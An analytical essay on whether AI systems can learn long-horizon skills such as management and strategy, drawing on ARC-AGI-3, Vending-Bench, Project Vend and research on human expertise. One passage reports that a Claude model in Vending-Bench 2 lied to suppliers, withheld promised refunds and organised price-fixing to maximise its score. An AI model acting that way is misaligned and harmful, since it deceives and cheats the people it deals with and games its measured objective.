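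In 2022 Cotra described the horizon for meta-learning without relying on evolution, as roughly the time a person takes to learn the average skill in the training set. That might be hours for a difficult video game and months for a new type of mathematics. This is a better basis for the argument because it concerns the task a developer would set. It still assumes that a model has to practise on skills that take people months to learn before it can learn such skills efficiently.

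### Why the horizon might be shorter

Cotra listed several reasons why researchers might get by with much faster feedback, even for work whose results take years:

- A model can imitate experts, whose actions already reflect what they know about long-term results.
- People can rate an action straight away, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefit appears.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into a complex decision, such as whether to sell a company. Developers can then train it to reach the same decision directly.
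- What a model learns on short problems may carry over to longer ones. If it works out the rules of arithmetic from small numbers, it can also add large ones.
- Long-range skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. The small size of the human genome may be a hint of this.
- Some valuable work comes in separate cases that last hours or days, as in parts of law, medicine and computer security.
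- A model may have to act only at the beginning of an episode, as in the example of an hour's work followed by a year's wait.

Cotra thought it would take time to develop the tools and experience to use these shortcuts fully, so she considered horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

Imitation and ratings are probably the easiest methods to apply, but both rely on people who already know which actions tend to turn out well, so they help less in fields where the experts have had little reliable feedback themselves. Applying skills learned on short tasks to long problems would avoid this difficulty, but it has to be tested for each kind of skill.

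### Can models learn an unfamiliar game?

In 2022 Cotra wrote that it would be evidence of efficient meta-learning if a model trained on several video games could then learn to play a new one decently from a few hours of experience. Predicting what happens on the screen would not be enough. EfficientZero, an AI system known for learning games from little data, took about two hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves. Cotra thought a person would understand what was going on within about a minute.

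The closest recent test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game, so trying everything lowers the score. The technology news site The Decoder reported that every leading model it listed scored below 1% at launch.

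*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's non-public games had reached only 7.78% by July. Part of the problem was that models kept too little of their earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model did much better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

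OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, made a much larger gain. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when it could also retain its reasoning. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a similar setup.

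In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the near-perfect result to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness clearly matters, since Zeng and colleagues used one to get about 99% on the public games from models that had scored poorly, without changing their parameters. Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. But letting a model remember its earlier reasoning hardly makes the test unfair, because human players remember theirs, and Astra scored 62.7% even without being able to do this.

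Current models therefore pass Cotra's test for small games, but they have not clearly passed it for games that take hours to learn. People finish ARC-AGI-3's games in minutes, according to The Decoder, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human test sessions lasted only 90 minutes.

Models are also improving at longer games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that the best models now win the card-based strategy game more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, the best models could barely win at all. However, players have written a great deal about the game over the years, so this is better evidence of planning than of learning from scratch.

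AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so it is hard to know how Astra gained its ability. It may be a by-product of next-word prediction and reinforcement learning on other tasks. Astra may also have practised on many similar games, which would be meta-learning with episodes of minutes or hours. Neither explanation involves waiting months for feedback. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to learn simple games with a short horizon, but much weaker evidence about skills that take a person months to learn.

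### Learning that lasts

Astra kept what it learned about a game in its context, the text and reasoning available to a model while it works. Its parameters did not change, so it would start the next job with the same abilities as before unless someone gave it its old notes. With continual learning, experience on the job would improve the model permanently.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in 2025 that language models' lack of continual learning was the main obstacle to replacing office workers with them. New employees are often not much use at first, but they become valuable as they learn how the organisation works and correct their own mistakes. Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then writing instructions for the next. No student would learn to play well this way, even with excellent instructions.

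The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this argument for knowledge that a model can write down, such as the rules of a small game, but not for skills that are hard to put into words or for work that takes months. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft, where Astra got further than any other AI system. After an explosion killed its character, though, it spent several hours growing potatoes. Minecraft is extremely well documented, so unfamiliar rules were probably not the problem. This is only one run, but it suggests that a model that performs well for an hour may still show poor judgement over a week.

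Continual learning would also reduce the amount of slow feedback needed in training. A model that kept learning at work could learn from a year-long project when the result came in, as an employee does. Without continual learning, a model can keep a note of the result, but any lasting change to its skills has to wait until developers collect such outcomes and train a new version. Retraining is a poor way to teach a model lessons that apply to only one company.

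## What can managers, strategists and founders learn from delayed outcomes?

A model that kept learning at work could learn about its decisions only what it could infer from their results. In management and strategy, that is often very little, because results come late and also depend on luck and other people's actions. A rival may cut its prices in the month a new product appears, or a recession may begin. Managers also rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A company that opens a factory abroad can't observe how it would have done had it stayed at home, and nobody learns how the rejected candidate would have run the sales team.

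### How many ventures would it take?

Suppose one strategy for founding a company succeeds 15% of the time and another succeeds 10% of the time. This is a large difference, since the better strategy produces half as many successes again. When every outcome is either a success or a failure, the square of the noise is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate, here 12.5%. The sample-size rule then gives

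*n* ≈ 16 × (0.125 × 0.875) / 0.05² = 700

ventures in each group. If a venture takes five years to succeed or fail, that is 3,500 venture-years a group.

No founder starts nearly that many companies. Someone who starts five has a 59% chance that all of them fail with the worse strategy and a 44% chance with the better one. Five failures in a row are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the worse strategy, which gives the founder little reason to change strategy.

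An AI system could combine the experience of many companies, but living through them all would take a lot of compute. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 7,000 venture-years in the two groups equal 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> subjective seconds. At Cotra's central guess of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, this single comparison would take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about five times the limit Kaplan gives for the entire training of most of 2026's Claude models. Even if gradient descent needed fewer ventures, it would still need a source for them, and a simulated market is only as good as its assumptions about customers and rivals.

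Serious mistakes are much easier to detect from outcomes. It takes only about 64 ventures of each kind to tell a strategy that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time, so an industry can learn to avoid terrible strategies long before it can rank the decent ones.

### When the delay itself misleads

People can misread their results even when luck plays almost no part and the delay is only a few weeks. The best-known demonstration is the beer distribution game, which management students have played since the late 1950s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next in the chain and waits about a month for it to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, and the players may not discuss their plans.

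*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. Customer demand changed only once, from four cases a week to eight in week 5. Yet the factories' orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, then collapsed as unwanted stock piled up. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule simulated with the same limited information.

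To find out why, Sterman fitted a decision rule to each player's orders. On average the players took account of only 34% of the beer they had ordered but not yet received, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. The players' own orders had caused the swings, but most of them blamed events outside their control. Someone who believes customers are erratic will try to forecast demand better and won't learn to change how they order.

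Sterman collected 48 games and discarded the 37 with serious bookkeeping errors, so the results come from the more careful teams. The players' limited view of the chain does not fully explain the swings either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the swings persisted when every player knew how demand was distributed. Sterman (1989) found something similar in *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making*, where most people who managed investment in a simulated economy caused costly cycles even with complete information. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, found that delays also made people perform worse in a production task.

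These experiments are better evidence about first attempts than about learning. A beer game takes 90 minutes, and a player who repeated it ten times would probably start counting the beer already ordered but not yet delivered. But few managers get to face the same situation that many times.

### Learning from the steps along the way

A chess player does not need to finish a game to know that losing a queen was bad. The player has learned from experience which positions tend to lead to a win, so a change of position already provides feedback. Organisations might learn in the same way if they could recognise the intermediate results that tend to lead to a good outcome.

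Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, tested this idea in a simulation. It amounts to an organisation facing ten switches, each of which can be on or off. Only one of the 1,024 combinations earns a reward, and the organisation can flip at most one switch at a time. It starts from a random combination, searches until it finds the reward, and then starts again from another random combination. After every move, it updates its estimate of how valuable that move was:

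*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*R* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. *R* is the immediate reward, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The learning rate *α* is 0.2, and *γ* sets how much credit an action gets for leading to a situation with a high estimated value. If *γ* is zero, only the final action before the reward gets credit. If *γ* is 0.9, the action before that gets some credit on the next search, and over many searches the credit spreads backwards through the maze.

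The first search took more than 1,000 moves on average. After 100 searches, organisations with *γ* at zero still needed about 192 moves, while those with *γ* at 0.9 needed about 22. The reward came just as late in both cases, but the second group had in effect built its own proxy measure for the reward. *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment* reports that a model based on stepping stones also fits the learning curves of people in experiments.

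When Denrell and colleagues gave credit for a result to the last 30 moves instead of one, the organisations improved faster at first but then got stuck at a worse level. Most of those moves had been random wandering, which the organisations turned into routine. Levitt and March had described this problem in 1988 as superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned from experience but have connected the wrong action to the result. For example, a chief executive who credits a reorganisation for profits that came from a rising market may repeat it at the next company.

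Any level of staff turnover made results even worse in the simulation. Good moves depended on the next person also knowing what to do, but the people who replaced experienced staff had no beliefs about the task. Real managers often change jobs before the results of their decisions arrive. An AI system that kept its memory would have an advantage here.

The simulation also makes learning easier because luck plays no part, the reward never moves, and the organisation gets 100 attempts. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, used the same kind of learning rule but made the payoff depend on several past actions. The organisation chose among three actions in each period. With a delay of *K* periods, the best strategy was to choose one particular action *K* times in a row, earning nothing, and then choose a different one that paid off. Similarly, a firm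 might train its staff for years before it sees a return.

The time the organisations took to settle on a strategy closely followed

learning time ≈ 10.8 × *e*<sup>0.964*K*</sup> periods,

so each extra period of delay multiplied it by about 2.6. With a delay of six periods, they took roughly 325 times as long as with none. Many also settled on the wrong strategy. In ten randomly chosen runs with a delay of four periods, only one organisation found the best one. The early steps of a slow strategy look worthless until the organisation has completed it, so most organisations gave up too soon and repeated some routine that had happened to pay.

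This is much worse than the proportional growth in Cotra's formula, probably because the simple learner treats every sequence of past actions as a separate situation. The number of situations therefore triples with each extra period, and nothing it learns about one carries over to another. A neural network can recognise that two situations are similar. But the linear relationship that Hilton and colleagues found came from a task that required no exploration, and Rahmandad's result suggests that exploration could make slow feedback require more training than the formula implies.

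More exploration solved the problem but took a long time. When the organisations tried actions at random for the first 60% of the run, between 84% and 97% of them found the best strategy, depending on the delay. At the longest delay, the run lasted 24,000 periods, which would be 6,000 years if each period were a quarter of a year. More exploration helped much less in another experiment, where the payoffs changed halfway through, because the organisations kept returning to outdated routines based on their old beliefs.

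Rahmandad and Gary (2020) later found a similar pull towards quick returns in people. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, participants ran a simulated service firm. An earlier version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes an experiment with 249 people recruited online, who set pay and the structure of the work over four practice rounds of 24 quarters each. They could keep labour cheap and tasks simple, or invest in skilled staff. Investing in skilled staff was 50% more profitable in the long run, but the costs came first.

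Longer delays pushed participants towards cheap labour and lowered the profits of the strategies they finally chose. The effect was reliable but modest. Delay, noise and participants' backgrounds together explained only 3% to 7% of the differences between people. Experienced managers were also drawn to quick returns. They trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, so they did worse when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected.

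### Do founders learn anything?

Some founders seem to have a skill that carries over from one company to the next. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers and colleagues studied founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again. First-time founders had about a 20% chance, and founders whose previous company had failed did barely better than that.

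Founders who had failed before did not clearly outperform first-time founders, which suggests that they did not learn a great deal from failure. The comparison may hide some learning, because the most able founders are more likely to have succeeded and so to be missing from the group that failed. The later success of founders who had already succeeded doesn't prove that they learned from their first company either. They may have been better from the start, and a past success attracts investors, staff and customers to the next venture. Gompers and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to skill at choosing the right industry and year.

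Clearer evidence from randomised trials suggests that founders learn more when they arrange for faster feedback. Camuffo and colleagues gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market. They taught half of them to work like scientists by setting out why their idea should succeed, deriving predictions and testing these rigorously. The other half followed their own intuition about how to judge the idea. Over about a year, the founders with the scientific training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

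A larger study by Camuffo and colleagues in 2024 combined four trials covering 759 firms. The trained founders were more likely to abandon an idea, and they tended to change their idea once or twice rather than never or many times.

An invented example shows how much an early test can save. Suppose that within three months, 50% of the ventures using the better strategy have found paying customers, compared with 40% of the others. By the sample-size rule, the test then needs about 400 ventures in each group, which is not far below 700. But 400 ventures at three months each make 100 venture-years, instead of 3,500. The early test is useful only if early customers are a good sign of lasting success, which they aren't for products that sell well to enthusiasts and to nobody else.

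The trials have the same limitation, since a year of revenue is a proxy for building a successful company. They are good evidence that people can learn to reject bad ideas sooner, but it would take much longer to find out whether the training produces more companies that last.

### One company at a time

Some of this work divides into separate cases, which is one of the shortcuts on Cotra's list. In Cotra's example, a venture capitalist learns about a company, decides whether and how much to invest, and then moves on to the next. A model that did this better than any person could be very valuable alongside human investors, even if it could not maintain long professional relationships.

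Dividing the work like this removes the years of experience between the decision and the outcome, but developers still have to wait for the outcome. They could avoid much of that wait by training on old cases, for example by giving the model what an investor knew in 2015 and scoring its decision by what has happened since. Pooling the records of many investors would also reduce the effect of noise. A founder couldn't assemble a data set of 1,400 ventures, though it would be quite small by the standards of a machine-learning company.

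Old cases also have problems. A language model may have read how a company turned out, and so be remembering the outcome rather than predicting it. The record shows how funded companies did, but not how rejected ones would have done with the same money. If a company that an investor rejected later succeeds, somebody else's money and advice have helped it. Lessons from a period of cheap credit also may not hold when interest rates rise.

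More importantly, the episodes are not really independent. Founders with several offers choose investors partly by reputation, so how an investor treats one company affects which companies apply later. After investing, a venture capitalist may help recruit managers, sit on the board for years and decide whether to put in more money. A model trained only to pick companies gets no feedback on reputation or on this later work.

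The division works even less well for the person in charge of a company. This month's discount affects what customers expect to pay next year, and a manager hired today will hire others. Cotra's example is a good argument that AI with short feedback loops could take over much of the work of analysts and advisers, but a much weaker one for founders and chief executives.

### AI systems in charge of a shop

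AI systems have already been tested on running very small businesses. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs released in 2025, a model manages a vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. None of the decisions is hard, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs.

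The models were not reliable, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that every model tested had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. The first two errors resemble those in the beer game, where people lost track of goods that were still on the way. The information about the deliveries was available all along, so the slow outcome was not the main difficulty.

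Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 95 failed runs in which teams of AI agents were answering research questions or writing software. They used the AI model Claude to trace each failure to its source. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often agents catch their mistakes. But it suggests that fixing some apparently long-horizon failures requires better use of existing feedback rather than years of additional training.

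In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first month or so. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15. Checking the purchase price would have revealed these mistakes without a long wait.

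In the second phase, the shopkeeper ran on newer models and had better tools, including records of customers and costs. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still persuade the shopkeeper to consider some very bad deals. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning done by people rather than the model, as they noticed what was going wrong and redesigned the job.

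Results in simulation have improved a great deal. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of the test. Some of its methods would have been a poor way to run a real company. The model promised customers refunds and did not pay them, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and organised price-fixing when competing against other models.

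The score was the bank balance at the end of the simulated year. A real company that cheated its customers might also look healthy after a year, then lose them or end up in court. Extending the simulation to five years would not solve this unless the simulated customers remembered being cheated and told one another. A model can learn to protect its reputation only if a simulation, a rule or a human judge takes reputation into account.

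### AI as an adviser

Advice is easier to study in the real world, because researchers can give it to hundreds of businesses at once. Otis and colleagues ran a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could use WhatsApp to consult a business mentor based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide.

The mentor had no effect on average revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% to 10% worse. In an exploratory analysis of their messages, the owners of weaker businesses seem to have asked about harder problems. They may also have been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of what current models could do.

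The mentor was not trained on the owners' results from the trial, though in principle it could have been. If profits vary between businesses by as much as the average profit, a trial needs about 6,400 businesses in each group to detect advice that raises profits by 5%. No human consultant will advise that many, but a company whose assistant already has millions of users could collect the results within months.

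## How do human experts become competent with so few complete episodes?

A chief executive may follow only a handful of strategies through to the end, and a scientist finishes perhaps a few dozen projects in a career. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. The curve they fitted to the number of papers per physicist has a median of about 37.

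It is hard to learn much from so few results alone. Sinatra and colleagues judged each paper by its citations after ten years. These vary widely even among papers by the same physicist, with a standard deviation of about 0.96 on a natural-log scale. Suppose a physicist tries two ways of choosing projects and compares the citations. By the sample-size rule, the physicist would need about 31 papers from each to detect that one doubles citations, which is already more than most of these physicists publish. Detecting a 50% increase would take about 90 papers from each, and a 10% increase more than 1,600.

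Yet universities and companies trust experienced people with work that lasts for years. People may learn long tasks from signals that arrive well before the final result. If so, a model might learn from the same signals. Or people may be less skilled at the long-range part of their work than others assume, in which case a model could match them without much long-range skill.

### Learning before the results come in

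Much of a long project consists of short tasks. As AI Futures Project points out, Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, such as programming the website, raising capital and hiring employees. People can practise each skill separately. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts improve mainly through "deliberate practice", in which they repeat a part of the skill they find difficult and get quick feedback, often from a teacher. Negotiating dozens of small contracts is good preparation for negotiating a merger, but it doesn't show a manager whether the merger is a good idea.

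Experts also learn to recognise patterns through practice. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and so can often see a good move without calculating every possibility. They estimated that this takes about 10,000 hours of practice, which works out at five to ten patterns an hour. A player may therefore learn much more from a three-hour game than whether they won or lost.

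Experts can use the patterns they have learned to test a plan before they act on it. Klein's team studied the commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually thought of only one option, though the team had expected them to compare two (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). The commanders imagined carrying out that option, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another only if they could not fix it. An imagined failure takes seconds and does no damage. But the method depends on how well the commander understands fires, and it may fail in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage.

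Klein adapted this idea to longer projects in an exercise called a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Earlier research found that people think of more criticisms when told an outcome is certain. That finding is a good reason to expect a premortem to uncover more problems, though it doesn't show how often the plan then succeeds.

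People also learn from events that happened to somebody else, or that almost happened. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) described how organisations can learn from rare events by studying each one in much more detail or by simulating experience they have not had. After a single failed product launch, for example, the people involved can examine hundreds of decisions and ask how each might have gone differently. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends learning from ordinary flights as well as from failures, because changes in everyday work can give early warning of trouble.

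Near-misses seem especially useful to learn from because they are more common than accidents and do no harm. But *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from them than from obvious failures. A near-miss ends well, so a manager can easily mistake good luck for a sound procedure. People who discuss a rare event may still settle on the wrong lesson. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) describes a trade-off between an interpretation that helps an organisation predict and control events and one that everybody shares.

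Apprentices learn from other people's experience, including knowledge that nobody has written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned these findings into a training programme, so new nurses no longer had to discover every sign for themselves.

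With experience, people also develop a sense of whether a project is going well. A research supervisor may see after a month that an experiment is unlikely to work. This sense provides feedback in place of the outcome, much as the estimated values of moves did in the simulation by Denrell and colleagues.

Such a sense can feel reliable even when it isn't. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about individual cases. He later called this the illusion of validity. Fast internal feedback is therefore useful only where something has made it match real outcomes.

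### When does experience produce skill?

Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will follow. The expert must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

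People can become skilled at tasks that involve luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment with valid cues, because better play reliably improves the odds even though a well-played hand can still lose. Poker players also see many hands, whereas a chief executive makes only a few major acquisitions, which may be too few to learn the signs of a good one even if such signs exist.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that earlier researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of task. The review found real expertise in chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges, physicists and mathematicians. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, intelligence analysts and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of the job well and others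 badly.

Kahneman and Klein think this mixture is normal, and it matters a lot for long tasks. A financial analyst may get plenty of good feedback on short-term judgements and become justifiably confident in them. Feedback on the analyst's long-term judgements is, in their words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", but the confidence often carries over. Colleagues and clients can make the same mistake. Someone who runs meetings well, understands the accounts and negotiates skilfully looks like a good strategist, though none of these shows skill at choosing a strategy.

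Even quick feedback can mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where feedback leads people to the wrong conclusion. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked each prediction by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. Seeing many cases with clear results made him more confident in a skill he did not have. An AI system whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict could learn a similar false lesson.

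The best-known evidence on long-range judgement comes from Philip Tetlock, who spent many years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. The experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody can say how.

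That conclusion is probably too strong for most of the work discussed here. A company's prospects over three years, unlike the course of a century, depend partly on things its managers can observe and influence. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people also forecast consistently better than others, on questions that mostly had an answer within a year. Still, Tetlock's results show that education and long experience alone do not produce skill at distant forecasts.

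Simple statistical formulas often do at least as well as experts on difficult predictions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the two. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Formulas can use weak cues that a person would miss, and they always give the same answer for the same case. But they need a large number of similar cases and a measurable outcome, which are hard to find for decisions such as whether to enter a new market.

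These findings imply that human experts are easier for AI to match in some kinds of long-range work than in others. If experts have little skill at a judgement, a model needs little skill to match them. Longer training episodes would help it do better only if the environment contained cues that people had missed. Without such cues, no amount of experience would teach it to make the prediction.

### Do scientists improve as their results come in?

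Physicists are on Shanteau's list of real experts, but solving physics problems is different from producing influential research. Sinatra and colleagues tested the latter more directly. They put each physicist's papers in order of publication and found that the most cited one was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. This pattern, which they call the random-impact rule, also held in the six other disciplines they examined, including biology, chemistry and economics.

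The rule is consistent with the common observation that scientists do their best work when they are fairly young. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first, but when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the dates of the most cited papers followed the same pattern. Physicists were more likely to produce their biggest success in periods when they published more papers, because each paper was another chance.

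Sinatra and colleagues explain these patterns with a simple model:

citations after ten years = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the potential of a project, which the model treats as luck, and *Q* is how well a scientist turns projects into cited papers. The estimated variance is 0.93 for the logarithm of *p* and 0.21 for the logarithm of *Q*. Differences between scientists therefore account for about 18% of the variation between papers, and luck for the rest.

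*Q* explains little about a single paper, but it makes a large difference over a career. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 30 citations in ten years. One with a *Q* of 10 who writes as many can expect about 250 for the best. The random-impact rule therefore describes when success comes in a career and doesn't imply that every scientist has the same chance of it.

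More importantly for learning, *Q* hardly changed. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in *Q* between the first and second halves of their careers was no larger than chance would produce. A physicist's most cited paper was also about as likely to come in the first half of their papers as in the second. If experience raised the citations of later papers by 10%, a typical physicist's most cited paper would come in the second half about 55% of the time, and a sample of 2,887 careers is large enough to reveal that difference. The lack of such a difference is good evidence that physicists do not become much better at writing highly cited papers after they start publishing.

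Scientists may still learn a great deal from experience. A first paper usually comes after years of study and supervised research, so much of the learning may already have happened. A paper's citations also depend on how it compares with other work in a field that keeps advancing, so a physicist who stopped learning would probably fall behind. Senior scientists may choose better projects but have less time to work on them. The main sample leaves out people who left research early, and nobody knows whether they would have improved.

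A combination of the two explanations fits the result best. Scientists seem to acquire most of their ability from training and other fast feedback, then gain little in measured impact from seeing how their own projects turn out over the following decades, as one would expect from the calculation with 37 papers. But citations are only a proxy for scientific value, so the evidence is weaker for the judgement that leads to important work few people cite at first.

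### How institutions make up for weak individual learning

An organisation can improve its decisions by selecting better decision-makers, even if no one learns to decide better. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 managers out of 1,000 make good strategic decisions 70% of the time and the other 900 do so 50% of the time. If each makes five decisions, about 17 of the skilled managers and 28 of the others will get all five right. If a company promotes only people with perfect records, about 37% of those it promotes will be skilled, compared with 10% of all the managers. Selection can therefore be very useful even when most of the people selected were merely lucky.

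People who succeed by luck are unlikely to realise it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, note that being promoted for good results makes top executives overestimate their control over the risks their organisations face. Selection can also be slow. Sinatra and colleagues find that about 20 papers are enough to estimate a scientist's *Q* with an error of less than 10%, but measuring each paper's success their way takes ten years. Universities have to hire long before then, so they rely on faster signs such as references and early publications.

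Organisations also preserve lessons in their routines, which Levitt and March define broadly enough to include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies. A new employee can follow a safety check without knowing about the accident that led to it. Aircraft factories provide some of the clearest evidence. The labour needed for each airframe fell as the total number built increased, roughly according to

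*C*<sub>*n*</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>

where *C*<sub>*n*</sub> is the labour cost of the *n*th airframe and *a* is a constant. Studies of such learning curves have mostly found that the total number produced matters more than the experience of individual workers. Much of the learning must therefore be in tools and methods that stay when workers leave.

However, a factory that builds thousands of airframes gets thousands of results, and a company rarely repeats a strategy that often. Routines can also keep an organisation using an inferior method. After years of practice with it, the organisation may get worse results at first from a better method, so it never uses the new one long enough to learn that it is better.

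A long project does not need the same people throughout, because so much stays behind when people leave. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asks whether the average AI lab employee stays for more than a year. If not, Alexander argues, a succession of people with horizons of less than a year can do valuable work, so AI systems should not need horizons of several years either.

If most of the staff leave before a project ends, people can contribute to it without seeing it through. But the time someone spends in a job is a poor measure of how much feedback they have learned from. A researcher who stays for ten months may arrive with ten years of experience, including results from earlier projects. The people who direct the laboratory may also stay much longer than average. In the simulation by Denrell and colleagues, staff turnover did real damage when the newcomers knew nothing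 about the task. Short stays work better when newcomers are already trained and someone else keeps the whole project on course.

### Which of these routes could a model use?

A model can draw on other people's cases and stored patterns more easily than a person can, because it can train on far more case histories than anyone could read in a lifetime. But the written record has gaps. It lacked the neonatal nurses' knowledge until researchers interviewed them, and hospitals often fail to report near-misses. Developers could fill some of these gaps through a form of apprenticeship, recording experts at work and asking them to comment on a model's decisions.

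Practice on parts of a task also suits model training, wherever developers can build an exercise and score the result. Models can also simulate a plan before acting. In ARC-AGI-3, some did this by writing the rules of a game as a program. Markets are much harder to simulate, so a model may be no better than an executive at predicting how a five-year strategy will turn out.

Developers can train a model to judge whether a project is going well, using old records or expert opinions. A model trained on expert opinions would pick up the experts' shared mistakes, but it might avoid their inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test results. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. A model that imitates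 an expert may therefore judge somewhat better than the expert, at least for repeated decisions based on the same few measurements.

A model that works in an established company can follow the company's routines and leave notes for the next model, much as short-term staff do. But without continual learning, it would not build up lasting experience from one job to the next as people do. It also lacks the evolutionary history that may help people learn from so few examples.

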